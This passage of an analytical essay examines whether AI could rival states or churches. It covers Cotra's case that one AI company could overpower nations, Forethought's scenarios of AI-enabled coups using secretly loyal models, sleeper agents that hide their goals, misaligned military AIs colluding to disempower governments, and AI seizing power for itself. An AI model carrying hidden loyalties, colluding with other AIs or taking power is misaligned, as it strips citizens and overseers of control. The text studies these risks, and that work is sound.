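Some states already get most of their income from sources other than their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether this makes them less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Oil exporters were more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East, even after he allowed for other differences between countries. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. He found tentative support for the ideas that rulers with oil money keep taxes low and buy off opposition, and that they spend more on security forces.

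Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that a badly governed country may end up relying on oil because it fails to build other industries, so comparing countries can't show that oil causes bad government. They therefore followed each country over many decades, in some cases starting in the nineteenth century. Countries didn't become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and many of the tests pointed slightly the other way.

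Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014 and found that oil's effect depended on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and from about 1980 oil seemed to make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. The evidence is stronger that oil helps dictators stay in power than that it brings down established democracies. Norway was a democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has remained one. Most Norwegians also have jobs and pay tax, so their state still needs them, whereas a state that relied on AI might not need its citizens.

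If Andersen and Ross are right, AI's effect on governments depends largely on who gets the money. A government that taxed AI heavily could come to resemble an oil state. If AI companies kept their profits or moved them abroad, the government would lose its income from workers without replacing it. It would then be poor and lack an oil state's freedom to ignore its citizens.

The comparison with oil states can also exaggerate how badly they treat their people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Gulf monarchies give their citizens public jobs, health care and cheap fuel, but little say in government. A state funded by AI might do the same. The paper proposes taxing AI by the amount of text and other data it processes, and passing the law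 before governments lose their reasons to help. The tax could pay for generous benefits, but it would also make the state's income more like oil revenue.

Oil has never replaced soldiers, police or clerks, and it takes workers to pump it. Iran's oil workers shut down most of the country's production in late 1978, and the Shah fled in January 1979. If AI could do the work of the police and also run the power stations and data centres, no group of workers could shut them down by striking. A state that lived on AI might therefore need its people even less than oil states do. Oil states have existed for decades, but no state has yet lived mainly on AI, so the comparison is speculative.

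### Decisions that officials can no longer check

Officials can lose control of decisions even in a state that still depends on its taxpayers. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares this with the history of the Chinese court. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself. The provinces sent far more documents than one man could read, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve these drafts, in red ink. Approving a draft took a stroke of the brush, but to reject one he had to work through the case and write his own reply, so in most cases the secretaries' draft became the decision.

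A language model that drafts a minister's replies puts her in a similar position, and it may also choose what she reads. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, court eunuchs carried urgent messages to the emperor and gradually came to decide which ones he saw first. If news of a famine reached him only after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect his decision. Similarly, if a system searches a ministry's files and displays only the ten most relevant, the minister doesn't see what is in the eleventh.

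Suppose an official has 200 AI recommendations to approve or reject in an eight-hour day, and reading a file properly takes half an hour. She can read sixteen and has to approve the other 184 unread. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, she receives four bad ones a day and catches about one every three days. She also has a personal reason not to overrule the software. Niu points out that an official who does so and turns out to be wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows it can say that the system is usually reliable.

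Her checks are still useful. If she picks the files at random, she will have read about 320 of them after a month, enough to give the ministry a fair idea of how often the software is wrong. The ministry could then correct or replace the software, even though no human had really decided most of the cases. It would lose this ability if staff read only the files that the software marked as doubtful.

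Checking works better when someone has a reason to look for mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which Niu uses to show how easily people accept a fluent draft, a lawyer filed a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The other side's lawyers looked for the precedents and couldn't find them, and the judge imposed a fine. When an official approves a benefit decision, there is usually no opposing lawyer to look for mistakes.

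In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used software to score claims for the risk of fraud and treated dual nationality as a warning sign. Officers could in theory review each file, but according to Niu, a high score sent a family into harsh debt collection with almost no way to prove their innocence. In 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice.

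The software was only part of the cause. The inquiry also blamed ministers, parliament and the courts, because officials took the law to require parents to repay a whole year's benefit over small errors. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Dutch institutions could still hold a government to account, though it took them years.

Niu suspects that many AI failures never become public. He compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Efficient offices might be dealing with failures before anyone outside hears of them, or they might have fewer failures. Both explanations are consistent with a low count of public incidents.

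The comparison with the Ming court has limits too. Zhang Juzheng, a grand secretary who dominated the government for ten years, died in 1582. The emperor then stripped him of his titles and seized his family's property. An emperor who rarely used his power could still use it when he cared enough. To take decisions back from software, a modern minister would also need staff who knew how to do the work without it.

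### What happens to the staff

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that staff will lose that knowledge because AI takes over the tasks through which people learn their jobs. An official who has never decided a benefits claim herself will find it hard to recognise a bad recommendation. Hartzog and Silbey also think that AI removes the moments when colleagues stop, disagree and sometimes refuse, and that it isolates people who used to learn from one another.

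Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms behind an activity such as law or education, not a particular court or university. People accept those norms by practising them together every day. A court could therefore keep its building and its judges while the institution of law weakened. Hartzog and Silbey call AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and think that using AI as its makers intended will cause this damage, even if nobody uses it to attack institutions.

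Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that they seem to judge AI against courts, universities and newspapers as these ought to work. His abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. This is a fair point, although in Cohen-Sasson's figures, people without lawyers who used AI to write complaints did not win more often.

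Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026 and sided partly with each. He thought the question about the baseline was somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are right to look at how institutions work and not just at what they produce. But he thought commitment to institutions had been declining long before AI. His example is the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters revolted against the editor of a separate opinion section and the publisher gave way. On this view, AI speeds up a decline that people had begun.

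Horwitz says that Perlman wants to weigh costs against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey consider the danger great and irreversible enough to call for precaution. Most of their argument is theoretical, and evidence of institutions failing in the way they describe would strengthen their case for precaution. The claim about lost skills is easier to test and matters more to this section's argument. A ministry would have some protection against that loss if it made its staff decide a few cases each week without AI. Otherwise, it might discover the loss only when it tried to change suppliers.

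### Whether this would make AI a rival sovereign

Some writers believe that AI has already become a power alongside the state. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They compare this to how the law came to treat companies as actors, and leave aside whether AI is conscious or deserves rights. They count an AI system as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. For example, a bank that freezes an account because a fraud detector flagged it is responding to an actor in this sense.

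The definition is too broad to pick out a rival to the state. A railway timetable fits it, since passengers plan around the timetable, respond to its changes and cannot bypass it, but the timetable has no power over the railway. Niu describes many of the same facts without adding a new actor. In his account, people build a layer of software between officials and their files, and control moves to that layer because nobody has the resources to check it.

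Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves say that AI's legitimacy is "entirely derivative", because it comes from the people and institutions that rely on AI. Their cases support this. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign school grades after the pandemic cancelled exams. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools, the public objected, and ministers went back to teachers' assessments within days. The algorithm had no supporters of its own to insist on its grades. An embedded system is harder to remove. When a British welfare algorithm wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud, the department paused parts of it, but its logic stayed in use.

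Scott Veitch of the University of Hong Kong makes a bolder claim in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025). He argues that autonomous AI is becoming a rival source of power that law cannot classify as legal or illegal, because an AI agent is not a legal person and does not respond to punishment. His clearest example is an agent that runs on a decentralised network and controls its own money and computing power. He thinks authoritarian governments are as exposed to this as democracies.

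The law already deals with many things that cannot understand punishment. If a dog bites someone or a factory machine injures a worker, a court can hold the owner responsible. An AI agent without a known owner is a harder case, but it still runs on computers that somebody owns. Even if the police could not stop it, it would be evading the law as a fugitive does, and people would not begin to treat its instructions as binding.

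Neither fading pressure from citizens nor delegation by officials creates a rival sovereign by the tests set out earlier. In a state that lived on taxes from AI, the government would still make and enforce the law, and other states would still recognise it. Bodin would call that state sovereign regardless of whom it benefited. Acemoglu and Robinson would probably see it leaving the narrow corridor on the despotic side, and it could do so without passing any repressive laws.

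Delegation comes closer to creating a rival, because it threatens the state's ability to take a decision back. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes governments that hold formal authority but lack the technical means to use it. A minister whose department could no longer run without an AI system would be in that position. If that dependence were permanent, the system's role would no longer be a loan in Bodin's sense.

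Some people would accept that. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand control to aligned AI might be a grave mistake, because humans are selfish and often incompetent. A future government might view letting humans make big decisions much as we would view letting a ten-year-old make them. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* instead proposes a "Non-Delegable Core", which would keep any decision that exercises governing authority within a structure of accountability, however good the software was. The two disagree about what government is for. A sufficiently wise system could take over if government exists only to make good decisions, but better software would not be a substitute if citizens are also entitled to an answer from someone they can remove.

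## The argument that one AI company could come to rival the state

Citizens can vote out a minister but not the head of an AI company. In September 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the General Assembly that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). The next day the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic attended the Security Council as guests, without the votes that member states have, to brief it on the risks of AI.

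No company's income comes close to that of a large state. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. A company would need a source of power besides money to rival the United States, and some writers think advanced AI could provide it.

### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, set out the case in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). Her argument has five steps:

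1. People come to need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and patch the flaws that AI can discover. Auditors may need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and if drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, the police might need drones too. Every country's armed forces end up depending on AI because their enemies use it.
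2. AI takes over more of the research that produces better AI, so progress speeds up. In an intelligence explosion it speeds up enormously.
3. A company that was a few months ahead when this began soon has far more capable systems than anyone else.
4. Neither human institutions nor other companies' AI can then protect people from the leader's AI. If Anthropic were the leader, people might have to rely on its model, Claude, to protect them from Claude.
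5. The company sells its best AI to the police and armed forces, which come to depend on it completely. Or it keeps that AI to itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

If the company sells its AI to the government, the software could obey the company's chief executive instead of the official chain of command. Cotra compares this to a US government run entirely by foreign double agents. If the company keeps its AI to itself, officials might not know how capable it is until the company uses it.

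Cotra also worries that misaligned AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate to disempower both governments. But her argument about companies applies even if alignment is solved, because an AI that reliably does what its company wants is what an ambitious company would need.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Cotra gives no figures for how a short lead turns into a large gap, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen. Count capability in years of progress at the normal pace, so that one system is two years ahead of another if closing the gap would normally take two years of research. Then:

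capability gap = lead time × rate of progress

If AI progress ran at ten times its normal pace, a three-month lead would be worth 2.5 years of progress at the normal pace. In December 2026, a company that far behind the latest models would still have the models of mid-2024, which struggled with programming tasks that take a person more than an hour.

A gap between the leading AI company and its rival takes time to develop. For example, the leader's AI might become good enough to make research ten times faster, and the rival's might reach the same point three months later.

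| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's position (years of normal progress) | Rival's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 5.25 | 2.75 | 2.50 |

After three months the rival speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. It would grow further only if the leader's pace kept rising, as it might in an intelligence explosion. At twenty times the normal pace, three months would bring as much progress as five years at the normal pace.

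Still, the rival reaches each level of capability only three months after the leader. The leader therefore has about three months to turn its advantage into something more lasting, perhaps by sabotaging the rival's computers or making itself indispensable to the government.

The calculation also assumes that the rival cannot use the leader's AI. If the rival could buy access on the day the speed-up began, both companies might move ten times faster, and the gap would stay at 0.25 years. Cotra proposes a rule with roughly this aim, which would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally. But the rule would put the most capable hacking systems on the market, adding to the dangers Hammond describes, and a company could weaken the rule by charging more than rivals could afford.

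Cotra also proposes making companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and she wants an outside party to check that companies follow both rules. She is less keen on keeping several companies evenly matched, because a tighter race would leave each of them less time to make its AI safe. In a comment on Cotra's post, Nate Sharpe asked whether it would be simpler to stop before AI can match human AI researchers.

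### How large the leads and the speed-up are now

Progress has sped up, though nobody has shown a tenfold increase. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) quotes this passage and advises readers to ignore what the companies say about risk, arguing that they have called for caution before and then released stronger models. This is a reasonable complaint about their sincerity, but it doesn't count against the claim that progress is faster, because faster progress would produce a quick succession of stronger models.

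Anthropic also said that AI now "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. This need not make research much faster. Suppose AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. A twelve-month project would take nine months, and a three-month lead would equal four months of normal progress. Research could become ten times faster only if the work people still did at their old speed made up no more than a tenth of the original schedule.

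The effect could be larger than in this example, because AI also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need computing power no matter how clever the researcher is.

Cotra wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. That was still roughly true of Anthropic and OpenAI in November, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But these scores compare released models, while Cotra's argument is about the lead in models the companies use internally. A company that was pulling ahead might have good reasons to keep quiet about it.

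A lead is also hard to keep when rivals can steal the research behind it. Hashim and colleagues report that in September 2026 security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy in October, whom the FBI arrested. If research ran at ten times the normal pace, theft that cut a three-month lead to one month would shrink the gap from 2.5 years of normal progress to ten months. The break-in also supports the first step of Cotra's argument, since it took a rival's AI to get into a company that should be among the best able to defend itself.

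Even with a large lead in AI, a company would still have to turn better software into power over people. It might design a superb weapon, but it would need factories and materials to build one, and neighbours would probably notice the testing. An army with AI that was 2.5 years out of date would still have its tanks, bases and nuclear weapons. Cotra thinks a vast workforce of superintelligent AI could develop threatening weapons quickly. She says this depends on how fast AI improves and how much of the work robots can do by then.

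### Coups from inside the state

A company might find it easier to take over a state's own forces than to build new ones. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They identify three ways AI would make coups easier if it surpassed the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

The first is that leaders could replace their human staff with AI that is loyal to them alone. A dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, as the KGB unit did in Moscow in 1991. He must also choose between able subordinates and safe ones, because a general who wins wars is well placed to lead a coup. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes how AI seems to offer rulers a way out of this problem, either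 by watching their subordinates for signs of disloyalty or by replacing them.

The conditions for a coup can arise without anyone planning one. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival country is arming. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. In a similar scenario, managers at an AI company reject ethical limits on an engineering system because the limits would slow it down. The system refuses illegal instructions but follows unethical ones, some of which could prepare the way for a coup.

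AI could also have hidden loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced most of the engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to the models they helped build. The army would eventually buy some of these models, find nothing wrong in testing and put them in charge of weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations. Inspectors would find such loyalties especially hard to detect if the company understood AI much better than they did.

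Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Forethought calculates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, an AI company in 2030 could run between one and ten billion copies of it. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people, compared with fewer than 4 billion workers in the world today. The company could use some of this labour to hack the army's robots and take control of them. It might not need many, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

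Hidden loyalties are dangerous even if no company has the large lead that Cotra's argument requires. A company no more advanced than its competitors could win the contract to run an army's drones. The danger would be smaller if the army bought from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, because a disloyal fleet would then face others that the same person didn't control.

In a coup, the company's leader would take over the state's offices and weapons rather than create a rival to the state. This fits the exception Weber noted for rulers with a dependable armed staff, and it goes further, because an executive with a reliable robot army would have no human staff to keep loyal.

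The leader would still depend on the machines. Gunitsky retells a story by Stanisław Lem about a suspicious king who kills his ministers and his family, then has himself extended mechanically until he and his capital are a single machine. With nobody left to betray him, he falls asleep, and his dreams start plotting against him. A coup leader whose AI was secretly misaligned could be betrayed in a similar way. Forethought thinks such a coup might succeed for a time, until the AI seized power for itself.

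In *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the report, Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) compare a coup of this kind with a takeover by AI. In both cases someone develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, but in a takeover it does so for itself and in a coup for a small group. They also think that a person who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country led in AI.

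A takeover might happen without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Hadshar discussed a future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Voters are getting rich and have little to complain about, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe. Officials would still issue every order, but by the test of who has the last word, the oligarchs would be in charge if the government gave way whenever they objected.

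### How likely a company is to get past its government

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous nonplus in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%.

Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who thought there was only a 50% chance of both would have to halve the figures, to about 12% and 4%, before adding anything for futures in which one of the assumptions fails. The estimates have wide ranges and come partly from the author's intuition and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitive estimates. They are useful mainly for showing which routes one careful observer worries about most.

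Heads of government account for most of the 23%. An autocracy might pull ahead of the democracies in AI, or the leader of a democracy might join forces with a top AI company, and these two routes have the highest estimates. nonplus gives company leaders a lower figure mainly because officials in their own government can notice that a company is growing too strong and step in.

The government has the means to restrain an AI company, at least for now. Such a company needs buildings, electricity and staff, and police can enter the buildings and arrest the staff. Officials have also shown they are willing to punish a company, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

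It is less certain that the government would see the danger in time. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, OpenAI confirmed in late September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator, the SEC, in the middle of the year. If a government learns late about agents on its own websites, it could easily miss a model that never leaves a company's data centre.

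A government must also be willing to act. In September, when the heads of the leading companies asked for federal legislation and a slower pace, Vice President JD Vance said people who were building Frankenstein should stop and not come asking for regulation. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, told the companies they needed nobody's permission to slow down. Later that month, Görgen writes, Trump and the companies' executives signed a "morally binding" commitment that left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

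By mid-October the administration was taking more interest. At its first meeting, a new government body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks and asked an official to set up a system for reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin. These steps would help officials see what companies were doing, but if research were moving at ten times its normal pace, a company could make 2.5 years of progress in the three months officials might spend drafting the report.

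nonplus's reason also applies only to a company's own government. The police in Brazil or Kenya cannot enter a data centre in Texas. Their governments could ban a company's products, but a ban would hurt more as their economies came to rely on those products, and it would not protect them from an attack. A company might therefore gain power over weaker foreign states long before it could challenge Washington, and it might do so with Washington's approval.

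The 8% figure also concerns control of humanity's future, which is a higher bar than rivaling a state. A company that dictated policy to a dozen small countries for twenty years would rival those states even if it never controlled humanity's future. The chance of a company rivaling a state could therefore be a good deal higher than 8%.

### Whether nationalisation would solve the problem

A reader posting as Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation of AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The president and his officials might gain a great deal of control over what companies train their models to value and when they release them. In a partial nationalisation, shareholders could keep their shares while the government made those decisions.

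This is plausible, even though the American government was leaving companies to regulate themselves as recently as September 2026. Governments' views about private property can change quickly in an emergency. In December 1917, the United States took control of the railways because they were struggling to move supplies for the First World War. If officials came to believe that one company was about to outclass the army, they would have a much stronger reason to step in. But they would have to act before the company could resist, and a fast speed-up would leave them little time.

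Nationalisation would stop a company from rivalling the state, but power would remain concentrated. In Cotra's scenario, police and soldiers depend on AI controlled by someone outside the chain of command. After nationalisation, the person at the top of that chain would control the AI. That person could use a loyal AI workforce for a coup just as a chief executive could, and would start with more authority. Most of nonplus's 23% already involves someone in that position.

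Forethought has published arguments for public control of AGI and warnings against too much of it. Its paper *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could grow into a world government, and tentatively concludes that a government should lead the project. A private AGI would by default be aligned to the chief executive or to the company's system of governance. Alignment to the chief executive would probably make him an autocrat. Alignment to the company's governance might do the same, because he could outwit the board or collude with it. Company boards also have not been designed or tested for governing political power.

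*AI-Enabled Coups*, by contrast, recommends that governments avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. The two positions are compatible, because a government can lead AI development without putting all of it in one project. Merging the leading companies would remove the competitors that might have kept any one of them in check. If the three leading American companies were about level and the nearest outsider was six months behind, a government that merged the three would create a project with a six-month lead over everyone else. If progress were ten times faster than normal, that lead would be worth five years of progress at the normal pace.

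A democratic government must face elections, courts and a legislature that controls its budget, and none of these can dismiss a company's chief executive. But these checks on government work only if people outside the president's circle know what the AI can do and whom it obeys. Forethought therefore wants the legislature to have its own technical experts, and rules to ensure that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A government that took over the AI companies in a crisis might be tempted to postpone such rules.

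The American government gave the railways back to their owners in March 1920, a little over two years after it took them. The president lost very little by giving them up, because he could not use trains to stay in office without winning an election. A president who controlled the most capable AI in the world would lose much more by giving it up.

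## The argument that AI could take over the authority of churches

If AI can win authority by persuasion alone, it should displace churches more easily than states. A government that fears an AI company can send police into the company's data centres, but a church has no police, and its members break no law by taking their questions to a chatbot.

### Harari's argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI could become the main expert on scripture and the intermediary between people and God, according to the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva. He started from the premise that AI will take over "anything made of words", All Israel News reports in *Bestselling Israeli author Harari warns AI will become Scripture’s new master*. That includes laws, books and the scriptures on which many religions rest. His example was Judaism, in which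 he thinks authority comes from knowledge of the sacred texts and not from personal experience. An AI can easily memorise every text and commentary, which no rabbi can do.

Chatbots can explain as well as remember, which makes the argument stronger. Suppose a Catholic woman wants to marry a divorced man. She may be embarrassed to ask her priest, who knows her parents, and he may not be available at night. A chatbot can explain the Church's rules on annulment immediately, at any hour and in her own language, and answer however many further questions she has. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) notes that people sometimes report feeling "more heard" by chatbots than by other humans. Printing gave believers their own copies of the scriptures, but they still needed someone to explain the hard passages, which AI can also do.

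Harari's forecast could come true in several ways. Believers might ask AI the questions they now ask clergy, and follow its advice. Some people might worship it. Or AI might make people trust religious authority less, so that they stop going to church without turning to AI or anything else instead.

### Who has the right to rule on a text

A well-known story in the Talmud answers Harari on his own example. Rabbis are arguing about whether a certain kind of oven can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer, whom the others have outvoted, calls on heaven to prove him right, and a voice from heaven declares that the law agrees with him. Rabbi Joshua replies, quoting Deuteronomy, that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. If the sages could overrule a voice from heaven on a point of law, a machine that had read every commentary would have no better claim to authority. Its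 answer might be correct, but the machine would lack the standing to settle the dispute.

The Catholic Church separates knowledge from office even more sharply. Since Augustine's dispute with the Donatists, around 400, it has taught that a sacrament is valid even if the priest who gives it is a sinner. Even an ignorant priest can absolve sins, which a learned layman cannot do. A chatbot might correctly predict that a church tribunal would annul the divorced man's first marriage, but only the tribunal can annul it, and the woman cannot marry him in church until it does.

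In 2024, the lay organisation Catholic Answers put an AI character called Father Justin on its website to answer questions about the faith. After a public backlash, it removed the character's clerical title within two days of the launch, Zheng and colleagues recount. The organisation could offer an AI that explained doctrine, but many Catholics would not accept one that appeared to hold a priest's office.

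Religious leaders who mostly answer questions are more exposed to competition from AI. In Sunni Islam a fatwa is usually a scholar's non-binding opinion, and someone who doubts it can ask another scholar. Many Protestants believe that every Christian can read the Bible for herself, with the pastor as a teacher. An AI that explains texts well competes directly with muftis and pastors in that part of their work.

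Clergy could also keep their offices but lose control of what they teach, as officials might. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* cites surveys which found that about 60% of American church leaders used AI at least a few times a month and that most pastors used it to prepare sermons. If a rabbi signed software-drafted rulings without checking them, Jewish law would still treat them as his, but he would be in much the same position as Niu's Ming emperor with his red ink.

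### How far believers trust AI

Many American Christians already say they would trust AI on spiritual matters. *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), by the religion polling firm Barna, draws on online surveys of 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later. Barna's research partner, Gloo, sells technology to churches. Thirty percent of the adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor, as did 34% of practising Christians and roughly two in five people under about 45.

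These figures include people who agreed only "somewhat" as well as those who agreed strongly, according to Christianity Daily. The question is also ambiguous, because someone who trusts neither pastors nor AI could truthfully agree that they are equally trustworthy. This ambiguity can't explain the whole result, since practising Christians agreed slightly more often than everyone else. But even people who trust AI as much as their pastor have no particular reason to replace the pastor with AI.

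| Barna's findings | Practising Christians | Protestant pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually | 48% | 12% |
| Would trust its advice on finding meaning or purpose | 54% | 6% |
| Would trust its advice on building relationships | 53% | 8% |
| Worry that AI will misinterpret scripture | 83% | 94% |
| Worry that AI will act as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |
| Worry that AI will replace pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |

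If 48% of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth and 83% worry that it will misread scripture, at least 31% must do both. Pastors trust AI far less than their congregations do. Few of them expect to lose their jobs to it, Christian Daily reports, but 65% worry that it could displace their guidance and about 70% that it could lower their congregants' trust in them.

Some Christians already use AI for Bible study. *4 in 10 Christians Say AI Has Helped Them with Bible Study* (Foust, 2026) reports another result from Barna's work with Gloo. Help with Bible study could mean anything from finding a verse to settling a doubt about the resurrection, so the result is better evidence of how common this use is than of how much depends on it.

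In two surveys of 695 Americans in 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked.

Most of that link came from a general habit of asking for advice. Devout people also consulted friends, relatives and other non-religious sources more often, and this accounted for 81% of the link in the first survey and 66% in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on morality accounted for a smaller part. The second survey also measured how much people valued deference to authority in general, but this explained nothing further once the researchers had controlled for the other factors. Each survey was taken at a single point in time, so the results can't show that religious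 practice causes people to consult AI. They do suggest that devout Americans are adding AI to the many advisers they already have, and that they still consult their clergy.

For about two months in 2024, visitors to St Peter's Chapel, a Catholic church in Lucerne, Switzerland, could sit in the confessional and talk to an AI avatar of Jesus on a screen behind the lattice. The chapel set it up with researchers from a local university and made clear that the avatar did not hear confessions. About two-thirds of the roughly 230 visitors who left feedback called the conversation a spiritual experience. These visitors had chosen to talk to the avatar and to give feedback, so they were probably more open to the idea than most churchgoers. The chapel also decided how long the installation would run and took it down on schedule.

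### Why robot preachers did badly

Experiments with robots in temples give more reason to doubt that AI could take over religious authority. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), by Jackson, Yam and colleagues, starts from the theory that people believe religious leaders whose actions show sincere belief. Someone who eats an unfamiliar blue mushroom shows that he thinks it is safe. In the same way, a priest who gives up marriage or a monk who fasts shows that he believes what he preaches. A robot can recite the same words but cannot make such sacrifices.

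The researchers tested this at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. A robot called Mindar, built to look like the deity of mercy, has preached there since 2019. They surveyed 398 visitors, some of whom had just heard Mindar and others a human preacher. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about eight dollars, and could donate any part of it to the temple. Because the two preachers gave different sermons, the researchers ran a second experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where they randomly assigned people to hear the same sermon from a robot or a human.

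People who had heard a robot preach donated less and were less willing to pass on the sermon's message, Jackson says in ZME Science's *Researchers tried out AI preachers and it didn't go so well*. They also found the robots less credible, but the gap was modest: robots averaged 3.12 on a scale from one to five and humans 3.51, according to a newspaper report quoted by Mind Matters (2023). In a third experiment, people read a sermon online, believing that either a preacher or an AI had written it. They again found the AI less credible, partly because they thought it had less of a mind.

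These studies test only part of Harari's argument. Mindar delivers the same 25-minute sermon every time and cannot answer questions, whereas Harari has in mind an expert that can answer any question about the texts. A machine that preaches badly might still do well in private conversation. The researchers also collected their data before most people had used a chatbot.

The result also depends on people knowing that a machine is involved. A pastor who reads out a sermon written by AI still visits the sick and buries the dead, so the congregation has the usual reasons to believe that he means it. AI could therefore strongly influence what churches teach without the loss of credibility seen with the robots, at least until the congregation found out.

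By installing Mindar, Kodaiji showed how a Buddhist temple can use such a machine without giving up its authority. The monks chose the sermon's subject and the hall where the robot stands, and they can switch it off. Mindar therefore counts as the temple's equipment under the replacement test set out earlier.

### Taking advice from AI and obeying it

A believer who consults AI about what to do obeys it only if she treats its answer as binding because the AI gave it. Nobody has yet tested religious obedience to AI directly, but experiments on moral advice come fairly close.

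In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Landes, Francis and Everett gave 189 people in Britain six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then discovers that he could get $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice that favoured either keeping the promise or taking the money. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. The advice moved people's answers by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but advice attributed to the philosopher moved their answers no further than advice attributed to ChatGPT.

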